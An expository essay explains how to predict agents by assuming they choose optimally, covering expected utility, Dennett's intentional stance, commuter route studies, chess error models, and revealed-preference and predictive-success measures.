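# Predicting an agent by assuming it chooses the best available action

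## What it means to predict an agent by assuming it chooses well

Economists, biologists and game theorists often predict what an agent will do by working out what would be best for it. The agent can be anything that makes choices, such as a shopper, a firm, an animal or a chess program. Schoemaker (1991), in *The quest for optimality*, found versions of this method in economics (people maximise utility), biology (the fittest survive) and even physics (principles of least effort). No agent always chooses well, and people forget things, misjudge them and act from habit. One explanation for why the method is still useful is that there are few best actions but many possible mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with chess, and the economist David Friedman gave the same explanation.

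### The parts of a choice

The philosopher Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. There are two available acts, going and staying. How going turns out depends on something outside the agent's control, namely whether the boat is seaworthy, and decision theorists call such a condition a state of the world. An act and a state together produce an outcome. The agent's objective ranks the outcomes or gives them numerical scores, in which case economists call it a utility function. Her beliefs are the probabilities she assigns to the states. Thoma supposes that she thinks the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, and scores the outcomes like this:

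| Act | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on a boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column is an average of the scores, weighted by the probabilities. For an act A with possible states S₁ to Sₘ and outcomes O₁ to Oₘ, it is

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ),

so the boat gets 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110.

An optimal act is an available act that does at least as well as every other, given the agent's objective and beliefs. Here the boat is optimal. If her confidence in the boat fell to 4/9, both acts would score exactly 100 and both would be optimal, so it helps to speak of the optimal set, meaning all the optimal acts in a choice. Below 4/9 she should stay at home, even though the boat and her tastes are unchanged. A near-optimal act falls short of the best by no more than a stated small amount. At the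 original 50%, staying at home scores 10 points less than the boat, and whether it is near-optimal depends on the chosen margin.

The predictor is whoever forecasts the choice, and the optimality assumption is the predictor's working assumption that the agent will choose from the optimal set. This assumes less than the word "rational" suggests. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) call an individual rational if she has preferences over the alternatives, knows which alternatives are open to her, and picks one that is best by her preferences. They place no limit on what she may prefer, so someone who always chose whatever hurt her most would count as rational.

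### Dennett's procedure

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gives the fullest description of the method as a way of forecasting. He compares three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to trace the electrical inputs through the circuits. In the design stance, one ignores the circuits, reads the program and assumes that the machine will run as designed. In the intentional stance, one works out the best move, given the rules and aims of chess, and expects the machine to make it. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for the physical and design stances to be practical.

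The three stances suit different problems. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) illustrates the design stance with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, it no longer works as designed, and one has to go back to physics to predict what it will do. Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but adds an assumption. The design stance assumes that nothing has broken, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is a good one.

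Dennett's procedure for the intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, what desires it ought to have.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires should do, and predict that.

Dennett supplies default rules for the second and third steps, so they don't require mind-reading. For beliefs, the predictor assumes the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. This slightly overestimates what people know, since they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs, which need a separate explanation, such as a trusted friend who was misinformed. For desires, the predictor starts with common ones, such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and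 adds whatever the agent believes is a means to those ends. The predictor also starts by assuming the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as evidence comes in.

Dennett illustrates how much calculation this assumption saves by imagining a contest between an ordinary human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. The human overhears a woman's side of a telephone call and learns that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and has been asked to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction, but it must compute, among many other things, the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away.

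Assuming that an agent chooses well only yields a forecast if the predictor settles the agent's objective and beliefs before seeing the act. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which can pass for a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will not move always comes true, but it is worthless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. It is tempting to do the same with people. As Dennett observed, when a forecast about somebody fails, we usually, and often rightly, revise our view of what they knew or wanted before we question their rationality.

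### A commuter with a dozen routes home

Suppose a woman drives home from work every evening and has a dozen routes to choose from. A predictor might assume that she wants to get home as fast as possible, look up the current travel time on each road, and predict that she will take the quickest route tonight.

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tested this forecast with GPS records from drivers in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Only 13.5% of commuting trips followed the fastest route exactly. The forecast did much better when measured in minutes. Across all trips, about half took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route would have, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer. But five minutes is a generous margin when the region's average commute is 24 minutes, and the 90% figure is less impressive if many of the routes drivers passed up would also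 have fallen within that margin.

The predictor needed four things to make the forecast, and can go wrong on any of them.

The most obvious is the objective. Zhu and Levinson cite earlier studies in which drivers also cared about tolls, stops, traffic lights, reliability and scenery. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared predicted routes with driven ones around the world and counted a prediction as correct only if the whole route matched. Predictions that assumed drivers want the fastest route were correct 38.9% of the time. Adding hand-set penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and using preferences estimated from other trips raised it to 49.6%. All three methods assume that the driver takes the best route, and they differ only in how they define "best". The trips came from people using the app's navigation,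 so some matches may be due to drivers following its directions.

The predictor also needs the right list of available acts. In Nottingham, the Google researchers found a good road that the map data wrongly marked as private because it had a gate, which nobody closes. A predictor relying on that map would expect drivers to take a long, narrow detour, and their actual choice would look irrational. The estimated preferences made up for the mistake by giving the gated stretch a large bonus. That corrected the forecast, but it also means that some of what looks like a preference in such a model is really a correction for the map's error. The predictor can also list an act that isn't available. The commuter may never have heard of the twelfth route, in which case she can't choose it, however fast it is.

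Third come her beliefs about the traffic, which may differ from the traffic.

Last, the predictor has to be able to find the best act. This is easy with a dozen routes. It is still manageable on a real network, which has too many routes to list, because a standard algorithm finds the best route without listing them all. Chess has no comparable algorithm, and Dennett noted that a human may fail to predict a good program because the program is better at finding the best move.

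### Best in fact and best given the agent's beliefs

The optimality assumption is that the agent does what is best given its beliefs. An optimal act can therefore turn out badly, and the agent may have no reason to choose an act that would have turned out well. Dennett's example is a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that it will go to the cheese. If the cat is out of sight, its hole is just as dangerous, but the predictor should no longer expect the mouse to avoid it. A predictor who knows more than the agent has to leave out that extra knowledge when working out which act is best.

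*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) applies the distinction to drivers in Seoul. Its model assumes that each driver takes the route that seems fastest to that driver, and infers from observed trips the travel times the driver must have had in mind. In one example, two drivers set out at eleven in the morning between the same two points. The route that was actually fastest took 11.5 minutes, and neither driver used it. Driver A took a route of 13.6 minutes. The model estimates that A expected that route to take 17.7 minutes and the fastest one to take 25.9. Driver B took a route of 12.6 minutes, and the model estimates that B expected it to take 12.0 minutes and the fastest one to take 18.3. Much of the difference came from a motorway on-ramp that is prone to jams, where both drivers seem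 to have expected a worse delay than there was.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the drivers how long they thought each route would take. The model's perceived times are those that make the observed routes the best choices, subject to a constraint that keeps them near real travel times, so the example illustrates the idea without testing it. The model does have some success at predicting trips held back from the fitting, where the predicted and actual routes shared on average about two thirds of all the road segments that either one used. Routes alone also cannot distinguish a driver who overestimates the delay at the on-ramp from one who hates merging, because both will avoid it. The difference hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's drive, but it would matter if somebody told both drivers the true travel time, because only the first would have a reason to switch.

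An agent's beliefs about other agents can also matter. A best response is the best action given what the agent expects the others to do. If the commuter expects the bridge to be jammed at half past five, her best response may be the river road, but perhaps not if she expects everyone else to take it too.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. Transport planners use a version called Wardrop's first principle, in which traffic settles so that every route in use takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker. Zhu and Levinson set out to test this principle.

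### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue about whether human beings are "rational" may be arguing about any of three claims.

The normative claim is that agents ought to optimise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2020) gives the orthodox view that, under uncertainty, an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, measured by the agent's own values. The psychological claim is that agents actually decide by weighing up the alternatives and taking the best. The predictive claim is that assuming agents optimise lets us predict their choices well.

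One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. Thoma points out that an act can meet the normative standard even if the agent calculated nothing. Thoma adds that the theory could be the right standard but a bad guide, if most people are poor at the sums and do better with simple rules of thumb. Osborne and Rubinstein grant that people rarely maximise anything consciously, but defend the model because people often behave as if they did. The best-known example is Milton Friedman's expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the physics. The commuter might have tried several roads in her first month, settled on a quick one and not thought about it since. The predictive claim would then be true of her, but the psychological claim would be false. If a colleague carefully compares all twelve routes every evening using an out-of-date map, the psychological claim is true, but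 the predictive claim is false for anyone who predicts from the real travel times.

Even perfect predictions of an agent's choices would not establish the psychology behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the utilities and probabilities that fit a person's choices need not be that person's actual desires and beliefs, although the fit is some reason to think they are. Schoemaker lists confusing prediction with explanation among the biases that optimality arguments encourage.

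Only the predictive claim is at issue here, and the direct way to test it is to compare forecasts with actual choices. Evidence that drivers never compare travel times would count against the psychological claim, but the forecast that they will take one of the quicker roads home would be as accurate as before.

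## Why few best acts and many others make the assumption useful

Predicting that someone will choose well can be useful even if that person often chooses badly. David Friedman defended the rationality assumption in economics on these grounds in *Price Theory* (1985) and again in a popular book, *Hidden Order* (1996). His argument differs from the billiard-player argument of his father, Milton Friedman.

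In the 1996 version, reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, Friedman imagines someone who is rational only half the time. Because there is generally one right way to do a thing and many wrong ways, a predictor who expects the right way will be correct about half the time. Predicting a mistake will almost never work, because the predictor still has to guess which mistake. Friedman considers 50% accuracy valuable, and says it would make him very rich at the racetrack.

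The argument depends on how much the predictor knows. Friedman (2001), in *Economics and Evolutionary Psychology*, writes that economists have "no good theory of mistakes". They know that people make mistakes, but can't tell which one a given person will make next. One summer he decided not to buy a parking permit at work, because he was more likely to cycle if he had no convenient space. A colleague called this inconsistent, since a believer in rationality should be able to choose between sloth and exercise without making driving less convenient. Friedman answered that rationality was an assumption he made about other people. He knew his own weakness well enough to predict it and plan around it. In a passage from his book *Law's Order*, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012), he says that he doesn't know most other people well enough to do the same for them. By this reasoning,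 a friend who knew about Friedman's laziness should have predicted that he would drive if he had a permit.

Dennett makes a similar argument about chess. Players often can't predict each other's moves unless one move is clearly the best. But a typical position offers very many legal moves, and only a few, "perhaps half a dozen", have any merit. Someone who expects a sensible move can therefore set aside most of the legal moves, even if they don't know which one is coming.

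### A model of an agent who is sometimes right

Suppose an agent has N available acts, of which k are optimal. With probability q the agent optimises, which means that it picks from the optimal set. Otherwise it picks at random from all N acts, each with the same chance. A random pick lands on an optimal act by luck with probability k/N, so the chance that the agent's choice falls in the optimal set is

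q + (1 − q)·k/N,

and the chance of any particular non-optimal act is

(1 − q)/N.

An average chess position has roughly 31 to 35 legal moves. If a position has 35 moves, one of them best, and a player chooses the best move half the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all 35, the chance of the best move is 0.5 + 0.5/35, or 51.4%. Each of the other 34 moves has a chance of 0.5/35, or 1.4%. The best move is therefore 36 times as likely as any other single move, even though the player chooses something else on almost half of all turns.

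Suppose the player is much worse and optimises only 5% of the time. The best move then has a 7.7% chance of being played, and each of the others has a 2.7% chance. A predictor who names the best move will usually be wrong, but would be wrong more often by naming any other. When there is one optimal act, its chance exceeds that of every other act by exactly q, so it is the best single guess for any q above zero.

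A predictor could also forecast that this weak player will miss the best move, and would be right 92.3% of the time. But that forecast leaves 34 of the 35 moves possible, so it doesn't help anyone prepare a reply.

The best single guess can still be a poor one. Information theory offers a way to measure how much the predictor has learned. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁ to p_N, the uncertainty about which will happen is

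H = −(p₁·log₂ p₁ + … + p_N·log₂ p_N),

in units called bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and 16 equally likely outcomes have four. A predictor with no theory of the player faces 35 equally likely moves, which is log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits. For the player who optimises half the time, the best move contributes 0.49 bits and the other 34 moves together contribute 2.98, for a total of 3.47. This is about as much uncertainty as there would be among 11 equally likely moves.

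| Chance that the player optimises (q) | Chance of the best move | Chance of each other move | Uncertainty per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 5.13 bits |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.09 bits |
| 0.5 | 51.4% | 1.4% | 3.47 bits |
| 0.9 | 90.3% | 0.3% | 0.95 bits |

At q = 0.05, the optimality assumption still identifies the most likely move, but it removes only 0.04 bits of uncertainty. At q = 0.5, it removes 1.66 bits, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about which wrong move the player will make if they err.

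### Forecasting ten moves in a row

The chance of at least one error grows quickly over a sequence of moves. Suppose a player, independently on each move, optimises half the time and otherwise picks at random among 35 legal moves. The chance of making the best move is then about 0.514 on each turn, and about 0.13%, or 1 in 770, for ten turns running. Someone who guessed at random among 35 moves each time would get all ten right once in about 2.8 quadrillion attempts. Although a ten-move forecast that assumes optimality is still almost always wrong, it is more than three trillion times as likely to be right as a random guess.

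One wrongly predicted sequence of moves is therefore weak evidence against the assumption. A predictor who watched the game and made a new forecast before each move would get at least three of the ten right about 95% of the time. Even a player who optimises 90% of the time has only a 36% chance of making ten best moves in a row.

These figures depend heavily on the moves being independent. Suppose instead that half of all players always find the best move and the other half always play at random. A randomly chosen player then has a 51.4% chance of making the best move on any one turn, as before. But the ten-move forecast is now right about 50% of the time, because it succeeds with every good player. A predictor who knows only how often players find the best move on average can't tell how far ahead the forecasts will hold.

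Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, multiplies chances in the same way, but with a more realistic account of error. The model is a form of logit choice, in which better acts are more likely but never certain. It considers only the two best moves in each position, and gives the chance of finding the better one as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)).

Here Δ is the gap in quality between the two moves, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ describes how large a gap must be before the player tends to notice it. If the moves are equally good, p is 50%, and if the gap equals Δ₀, p is about 73%. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners, so a beginner often misses a difference worth a whole pawn.

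Barthelemy applied this to positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid championship, looking eight half-moves ahead (four moves by each side). The difficulty of finding the whole best line averaged between six and seven bits for beginners, or a chance between 1 in 64 and 1 in 128. For experts it was often below four bits, or better than 1 in 16. Choosing at random between the top two moves each time would give 1 in 256. Barthelemy calculated these chances from the formula and assumed values of Δ₀, not from counts of how often real beginners and experts found the lines. They are probably too high, because the formula leaves out every move below the second best.

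The formula corrects one simplification in the mixture model, which uses the same q on every turn. Strong and weak players both usually recapture a queen, but they differ more when the best move is only slightly better than the next. So a predictor can be more confident about some moves than others, even with the same player.

### Why less exact forecasts do better

Dennett grants that nobody can predict exactly which stocks a trader will buy, or exactly what a politician will say in a speech, by working out what a rational agent would do. But a predictor may be very confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today, or that a particular politician will side with the unions against the party.

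Predicting that an agent will choose one of several good actions can be much more reliable than predicting which one. Suppose a chess player chooses evenly among six sensible moves 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from all 35 available moves. A predictor who names one of the six will be right 15.3% of the time, while one who says only that the move will be among the six will be right 91.7% of the time. Over ten such turns, the chance that every move is a sensible one is about 42%, and the chance of naming all ten moves exactly is about seven in a billion.

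The less exact forecast succeeds because it does not depend on how the agent chooses among acts that serve the purpose equally well. A politician can support the unions in many different sentences, and the forecast comes true whichever ones she uses. Dennett gives the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker's finger movements on the telephone and the vibrations of his voice could have differed in many ways without changing the order's effect on the market.

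This also lets us link forecasts together. Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Although nobody has seen this happen, the next steps are easy to guess. The President will meet the Cabinet, the Cabinet will support removing the Secretary from his duties during an investigation, reporters will write about it at a news conference, and readers of the resulting editorials will send in letters. None of these forecasts includes anyone's exact words. If each of ten linked forecasts had a 95% chance of coming true given the ones before it, all ten would come true about 60% of the time.

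However, some of this success would occur by chance. A trader who picked a few shares at random would probably not buy utilities on a given day either, so that forecast may owe little to insight into the trader's reasons. Dennett complains that astrologers' prophecies are sometimes so vague that almost any event can seem to confirm them. A fair test compares a forecast's success rate with how often it would come true by chance. For the six sensible chess moves, the chance rate is 17.1%, far below 91.7%. The economist Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success uses this kind of comparison.

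The number of wrong acts also depends on how finely the predictor describes them. If buying 500 shares and buying 501 count as different acts, there are many more wrong acts, but there may also be many more right ones. The predictor therefore has to count acts at the level of detail that matters for the forecast. For Friedman's own journey to work, there might be two acts, cycling and driving. With two acts and q = 0.5, the best one has a 75% chance, which is higher than 51.4% but a smaller improvement over guessing at random.

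The assumption also helps with forecasts about crowds. Friedman (2010), in *David Friedman on Behavioral Economics*, argues that random actions tend to cancel out when a predictor cares about the combined effect of many people. Suppose 1,000 players face the same chess position, and each optimises half the time. About 514 will make the best move and about 14 will make each of the others. A predictor can't tell in advance which players will err, but the share who choose the best move will fall between 48% and 55% about nineteen times in twenty. The errors cancel only in a loose sense here, because almost half the players still make a worse move, but their choices are too spread out for any one worse move to rival the best. In a market, where some people offer too much and others too little, the errors can offset one another more literally.

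### Why a small target proves nothing by itself

An agent who chooses at random is less likely to choose a best act when there are fewer of them. So we can't expect a best act just because there are few of them and many others. The legal move that comes first in alphabetical order is also just one of 35, and nobody would expect a player to choose it for that reason.

What matters is whether the agent lands in the optimal set more often than chance would bring it there. In the model, chance alone gives k/N, and subtracting this from the actual rate leaves

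q + (1 − q)·k/N − k/N = q·(1 − k/N).

If q is zero, the gain over chance is zero however few optimal acts there are. With one optimal act out of 35 and q = 0.5, the gain is 48.6 percentage points. For the same player, the alphabetical forecast does worse than chance unless the first move in the alphabet is the best one. It is right 1.4% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a player who moves at random, because the player's skill makes them less likely to choose a move that isn't the best.

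A correct forecast is more informative when it allows fewer possibilities. "She will move her knight to f3" rules out far more than "she will make a legal move." But a forecast's precision is no reason to expect the event, since an astrologer can also name one precise event out of thousands.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument has four premises: few of the available acts are best, the agent has a real tendency to choose one of them, its errors are scattered among the other acts, and the predictor can work out which acts are best.

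The number of optimal acts varies a great deal from one choice to another. A perfectly rational shopper facing a shelf of identical tins of soup may take any of them. If 30 of 35 acts were optimal, an agent who never made a mistake would choose an optimal act only 14 percentage points more often than one choosing at random. Chess positions also vary in how many good moves they offer. In Barthelemy's results, experts were most likely to face a hard line when neither side was ahead, which Barthelemy suggests is because such positions offer more viable moves. About 64% of the positions in the sample were within one pawn of equality.

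To show that an agent tends to choose the best acts, we need evidence about the agent, such as its past choices, or a reason to think that something has trained or selected it to choose well. We can't show this by counting acts. Even a weak tendency can make the best act the most likely one, but the forecast isn't much use unless the tendency is strong.

For the assumption to predict well, the best act has to be more common than any particular mistake, so it matters that errors are scattered. If someone makes the best choice 40% of the time and the same mistake 45% of the time, a predictor who knows this should forecast the mistake. Friedman accepts that patterned mistakes, the subject of behavioural economics, are a serious challenge to his argument.

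Finally, the predictor has to identify the optimal set before the agent acts, or the forecast will be as uninformative as the one about Dennett's lectern. In *Beyond Rationality?*, Friedman warns about a similar mistake in statistics with the story of a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a circle around each bullet hole. Every bullet is in the middle of a small target, but that is no evidence that he can shoot. Likewise, an act that falls within a small optimal set is no evidence that the assumption predicts well if the predictor chose the set after seeing the act.

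Mises Daily's *The Trouble with David Friedman's "Rationality"* objects that the best act is often something nobody has discovered yet. Entrepreneurs make money by finding new ways to do things, and an outsider is no better at predicting how they will succeed than how they will fail. The article also objects that, on Friedman's view, everyone who used the old method just before a new one appeared must have been irrational. This second objection fails because the optimal set contains only available acts, and a method nobody has invented isn't available. The first objection is right about inventions. Assuming that people choose the best available act doesn't help predict a new process, though once a cheaper process is running and competitors have seen it, a predictor can reasonably expect them to copy it.

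The model can include the predictor's own mistakes. Suppose there is one optimal act, the predictor identifies it with probability r, and otherwise names a wrong act, independently of whether the agent optimises. The forecast then comes true with probability

r·q + (1 − q)/N.

With 35 acts and q = 0.5, a predictor who always identifies the best act forecasts correctly 51.4% of the time, and one who identifies it half the time forecasts correctly 26.4% of the time. If the predictor must pick an act at random, r is 1/35 and the forecast is correct 2.9% of the time, even when the agent never makes a mistake.

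## How much the assumption rules out, and how that is measured

In the chess examples, the optimal set was small because the predictor knew what the player wanted. Without that knowledge, the optimal set can include every legal move. A player who doesn't care how the game ends is indifferent among all 35 legal moves, so all 35 are optimal. And for any single move, however foolish, there is a utility function that scores that move 1 and every other move 0, which makes it the only optimal choice for a player with that objective.

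Critics sometimes conclude that the optimality assumption is empty because anything can be described as a maximiser, even the lectern in Dennett's example. If the lectern fell over, someone could say that it wanted to fall.

The critics are right that the assumption alone can't rule out any single choice, since every choice is best by some standard. It rules out more if the predictor states the objective in advance, for example that a commuter wants the fastest route. A predictor who can't do that can still assume that the objective stays the same from one choice to the next.

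### What consistency rules out

Suppose a shopper has $5 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday apples cost $1 a kilo and pears cost $2, and on Tuesday the prices swap. If she buys x kilos of apples and y kilos of pears and spends all her money, then x + 2y = 5 on Monday and 2x + y = 5 on Tuesday. She buys one kilo of apples and two of pears on Monday, then two kilos of apples and one of pears on Tuesday.

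Each purchase makes sense alone, but no fixed ranking of the baskets is consistent with both. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket would have cost $4, so she could have bought it and spent the last dollar on more fruit. If she likes more fruit better than less, she must prefer Monday's basket. But at Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket would also have cost $4, so by the same reasoning she must prefer Tuesday's basket.

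Economists call this kind of check a revealed-preference test. A shopper reveals a preference for basket A over basket B if she buys A when B costs no more. If she also reveals a preference for B over C, she reveals one for A over C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if she reveals a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain like this, she never buys B when A is cheaper.

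The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that GARP captures everything the assumption implies for a record of this kind. According to Afriat's theorem, a finite list of prices and purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there is a utility function that every purchase maximises, and under which some small change to any basket would improve it. That last condition excludes total indifference. The theorem also gives a way to check. The purchases pass if we can find a utility number U for each basket, and a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar on each day, such that for every pair of days s and t

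U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − amount spent on day t).

For our shopper, the bracket is 4 − 5 = −1 in both directions. Monday's and Tuesday's baskets must therefore each have a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

The "anything is optimal" objection applies again if the predictor lets the objective depend on too many things. If the shopper's tastes may have changed overnight, or if pears on a Monday and pears on a Tuesday may be different goods to her, then both purchases can be optimal. Requiring consistency rules out behavior only if the predictor decides beforehand which differences between situations may matter to the agent.

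### A test that most random shoppers pass

Passing this test would not have told us much about the shopper. Suppose somebody with no tastes at all picks a point at random along each day's budget line. The Monday basket would have been affordable on Tuesday, with money to spare, only if it holds more than 5/3 kilos of pears. Monday's line runs from 0 to 2.5 kilos of pears, so the chance is

(2.5 − 5/3) / 2.5 = 1/3.

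The chance that Tuesday's basket would have been affordable on Monday is also 1/3. A contradiction requires both events, so the random shopper fails the test 1 time in 9. The area of the test, meaning the share of all possible behaviour that passes, is 8/9, or 89%.

In 1987, Stephen Bronars defined a test's power as the chance that random choices fail it. That chance equals one minus the area, and here it is 1/9.

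The test's power also depends on what the agent happens to do. Boccardi (2017), in *What Can Be Learned from Behavior?*, gives the example of someone who chooses first from a menu of a, b and c, and then from a menu of only a and c. Random choices contradict each other a third of the time. But if the person picks b from the longer menu, no choice from the shorter one can contradict it. Similarly, if the fruit shopper buys three kilos of apples and one of pears on Monday, nothing she buys on Tuesday can conflict with it. If she buys one kilo of apples and two of pears, a random Tuesday purchase conflicts with it a third of the time. The 1/9 figure is an average over cases like these.

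The budgets and prices can also leave a test with no power. Suppose the shopper has $20 on Tuesday instead of $5. Any basket that costs $20 on Tuesday would have cost at least $10 at Monday's prices, so she could not have bought it on Monday, and no pair of purchases can conflict. Household spending records have this problem whenever budgets grow a lot and relative prices hardly change.

More choices make the test harder to pass. Suppose the shopper makes n trips at each set of prices and her tastes are supposed to stay the same throughout. Random choices now fail if at least one Monday basket and at least one Tuesday basket land in the conflicting third of their lines, so they pass with probability

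1 − (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)².

The area falls to 25% with five trips at each set of prices and to 3.4% with ten. Someone choosing at random would rarely pass after twenty trips.

Tolerating small mistakes makes the assumption rule out less. Afriat's efficiency index measures how far a shopper is from consistency. To calculate it, we count an alternative basket as affordable only if it cost less than some fraction of the budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. Each basket our shopper rejected cost $4 of her $5 budget, so her index is 0.8. If a predictor accepts anyone with an index of at least 0.8, she passes, but so do 96% of random shoppers. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) describes experiments that handle this by comparing the subjects' indices with those of randomly generated choices. Even an index of 0.9 is little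 evidence of rationality if most random choosers would also reach it.

### Hit rate minus area

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success combines the two quantities. It is

predictive success = hit rate − area,

where the hit rate is the share of observed choices that fall inside the predicted set. A forecast that allows everything has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores zero. The forecast from the last section that a chess player will choose one of six sensible moves has a hit rate of 91.7% and an area of 17.1%, so it scores 0.746.

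Even if every shopper in town passes the two-day fruit test, the score is only 1 − 8/9 = 0.11. Suppose a predictor thinks that people like to split their money about evenly, and forecasts that they will spend between 40% and 60% of it on apples on both days. This range covers a fifth of each budget line, or 4% of all pairs of choices. If only 60% of shoppers behave this way, the forecast scores 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. It is far more useful than the consistency forecast, even though it is wrong about many more people.

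Selten gave axioms to justify subtracting the area from the hit rate, which is only one way to combine them. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) summarises these axioms. The score must rise with the hit rate and fall with the area. A theory that allows every outcome and a theory that allows none must score the same. Many formulas meet these conditions, so Selten added stronger ones, in two alternative sets. The first requires the score to change smoothly and comparisons between theories to depend only on the differences in their hit rates and areas. The second requires the score for two pooled samples to be the weighted average of their separate scores. Adding either set leads to hit rate minus area.

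Selten also considered which theory would get the best possible score. Subtracting the area from the hit rate gives the best score to the theory that allows exactly those outcomes that are more likely than average. Dividing the hit rate by the area would instead favor the theory that names only the most likely outcome, however often other outcomes occur. Dividing the difference by one minus the area has the opposite fault, because it favors the theory that excludes only the least likely outcome.

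In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, Beatty and Crawford (2010) applied Selten's measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They observe that when a household's purchases pass a revealed-preference test, it is hard to tell whether economic theory succeeded or the test was so easy that almost any purchases would pass. They concluded that correcting for the area can radically change one's view of how well the theory performs. For example, a pass rate of 95% gives a score of 0.65 if random choices pass 30% of the time, but only 0.01 if they pass 94% of the time.

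A positive score can still overstate what a theory offers. Cueva replaces Selten's formula with one based on data compression. The idea is that a good theory lets us record what people did in less space, because we can give short codes to the outcomes it predicts. If there are I possible outcomes and the theory allows A of them, the share of space saved is

hit rate − log(A + 1 − A/I) / log I.

For the chess player who optimises half the time and has one best move out of 35, naming the best move scores 0.49 on Selten's measure and saves 32% of the space needed to record the moves. For the weak player who optimises 5% of the time, Selten's score is still positive, at 0.05, but the record takes 11% more space than with no theory. The record is longer because Cueva's formula in effect assigns the named move a 51% chance, and the player makes that move only 7.7% of the time. Someone who knew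 how weak the player was could choose a better code and save a little space. So even when the best move is the right single guess, a predictor who relies on it too heavily can do worse than one who has no theory.

Cueva found the same thing in an experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate. The theories were about how much people care about each other's payoffs. The best theory that only listed the permitted choices had a positive Selten score but saved no space. Only versions of the theories that allowed for error saved space.

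### Theories with adjustable parameters

Area does not work as a measure for many of the theories economists use most. To see why, we can describe the shopper's behaviour by the share of her money she spends on apples each day. Her shares for Monday and Tuesday are a point in a square with sides of length 1, and a random shopper is equally likely to be anywhere in it. GARP excludes the corner where she spends less than a third of her money on apples on Monday and more than two thirds on Tuesday, which is 1/9 of the square.

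Suppose a predictor thinks she spends the same share on apples on both days, whatever the prices. This is optimal for anyone with the utility function x^α·y^(1−α), where α is the share. If the predictor doesn't know α, the theory allows every point on the square's diagonal. If the predictor is sure that α is one half, it allows only the centre. A line and a point both have zero area, so by this measure the two theories rule out equally much, although the one with a free α can fit many more shoppers. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, makes this objection to area in general, because a theory built from a formula with a few parameters typically has zero area, no matter how much behaviour it can approximate.

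Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's alternative is to measure distance. They generate made-up behaviour at random, adjust the theory's parameters to fit it as closely as possible, and see how much error remains. In its current form,

restrictiveness = average error of the theory's best fit / average error of a simple baseline.

A theory that can fit any made-up behaviour perfectly scores 0. One that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

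For the shopper, the baseline is an even split on both days, and error is squared distance. The average error for a random point in the square is 1/6 when measured from the centre and 1/12 when measured from the diagonal, so the theory with a free α has a restrictiveness of (1/12)/(1/6) = 1/2. For GARP, the average error is 1/486, because most random behaviour passes and the rest is usually close to something that passes. Dividing by 1/6 gives a restrictiveness of 1/81.

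| Theory of the shopper | Area | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices fit some fixed tastes (GARP) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| She spends the same unknown share on apples each day | 0 | 0.5 |
| She spends half on apples each day | 0 | 1 |

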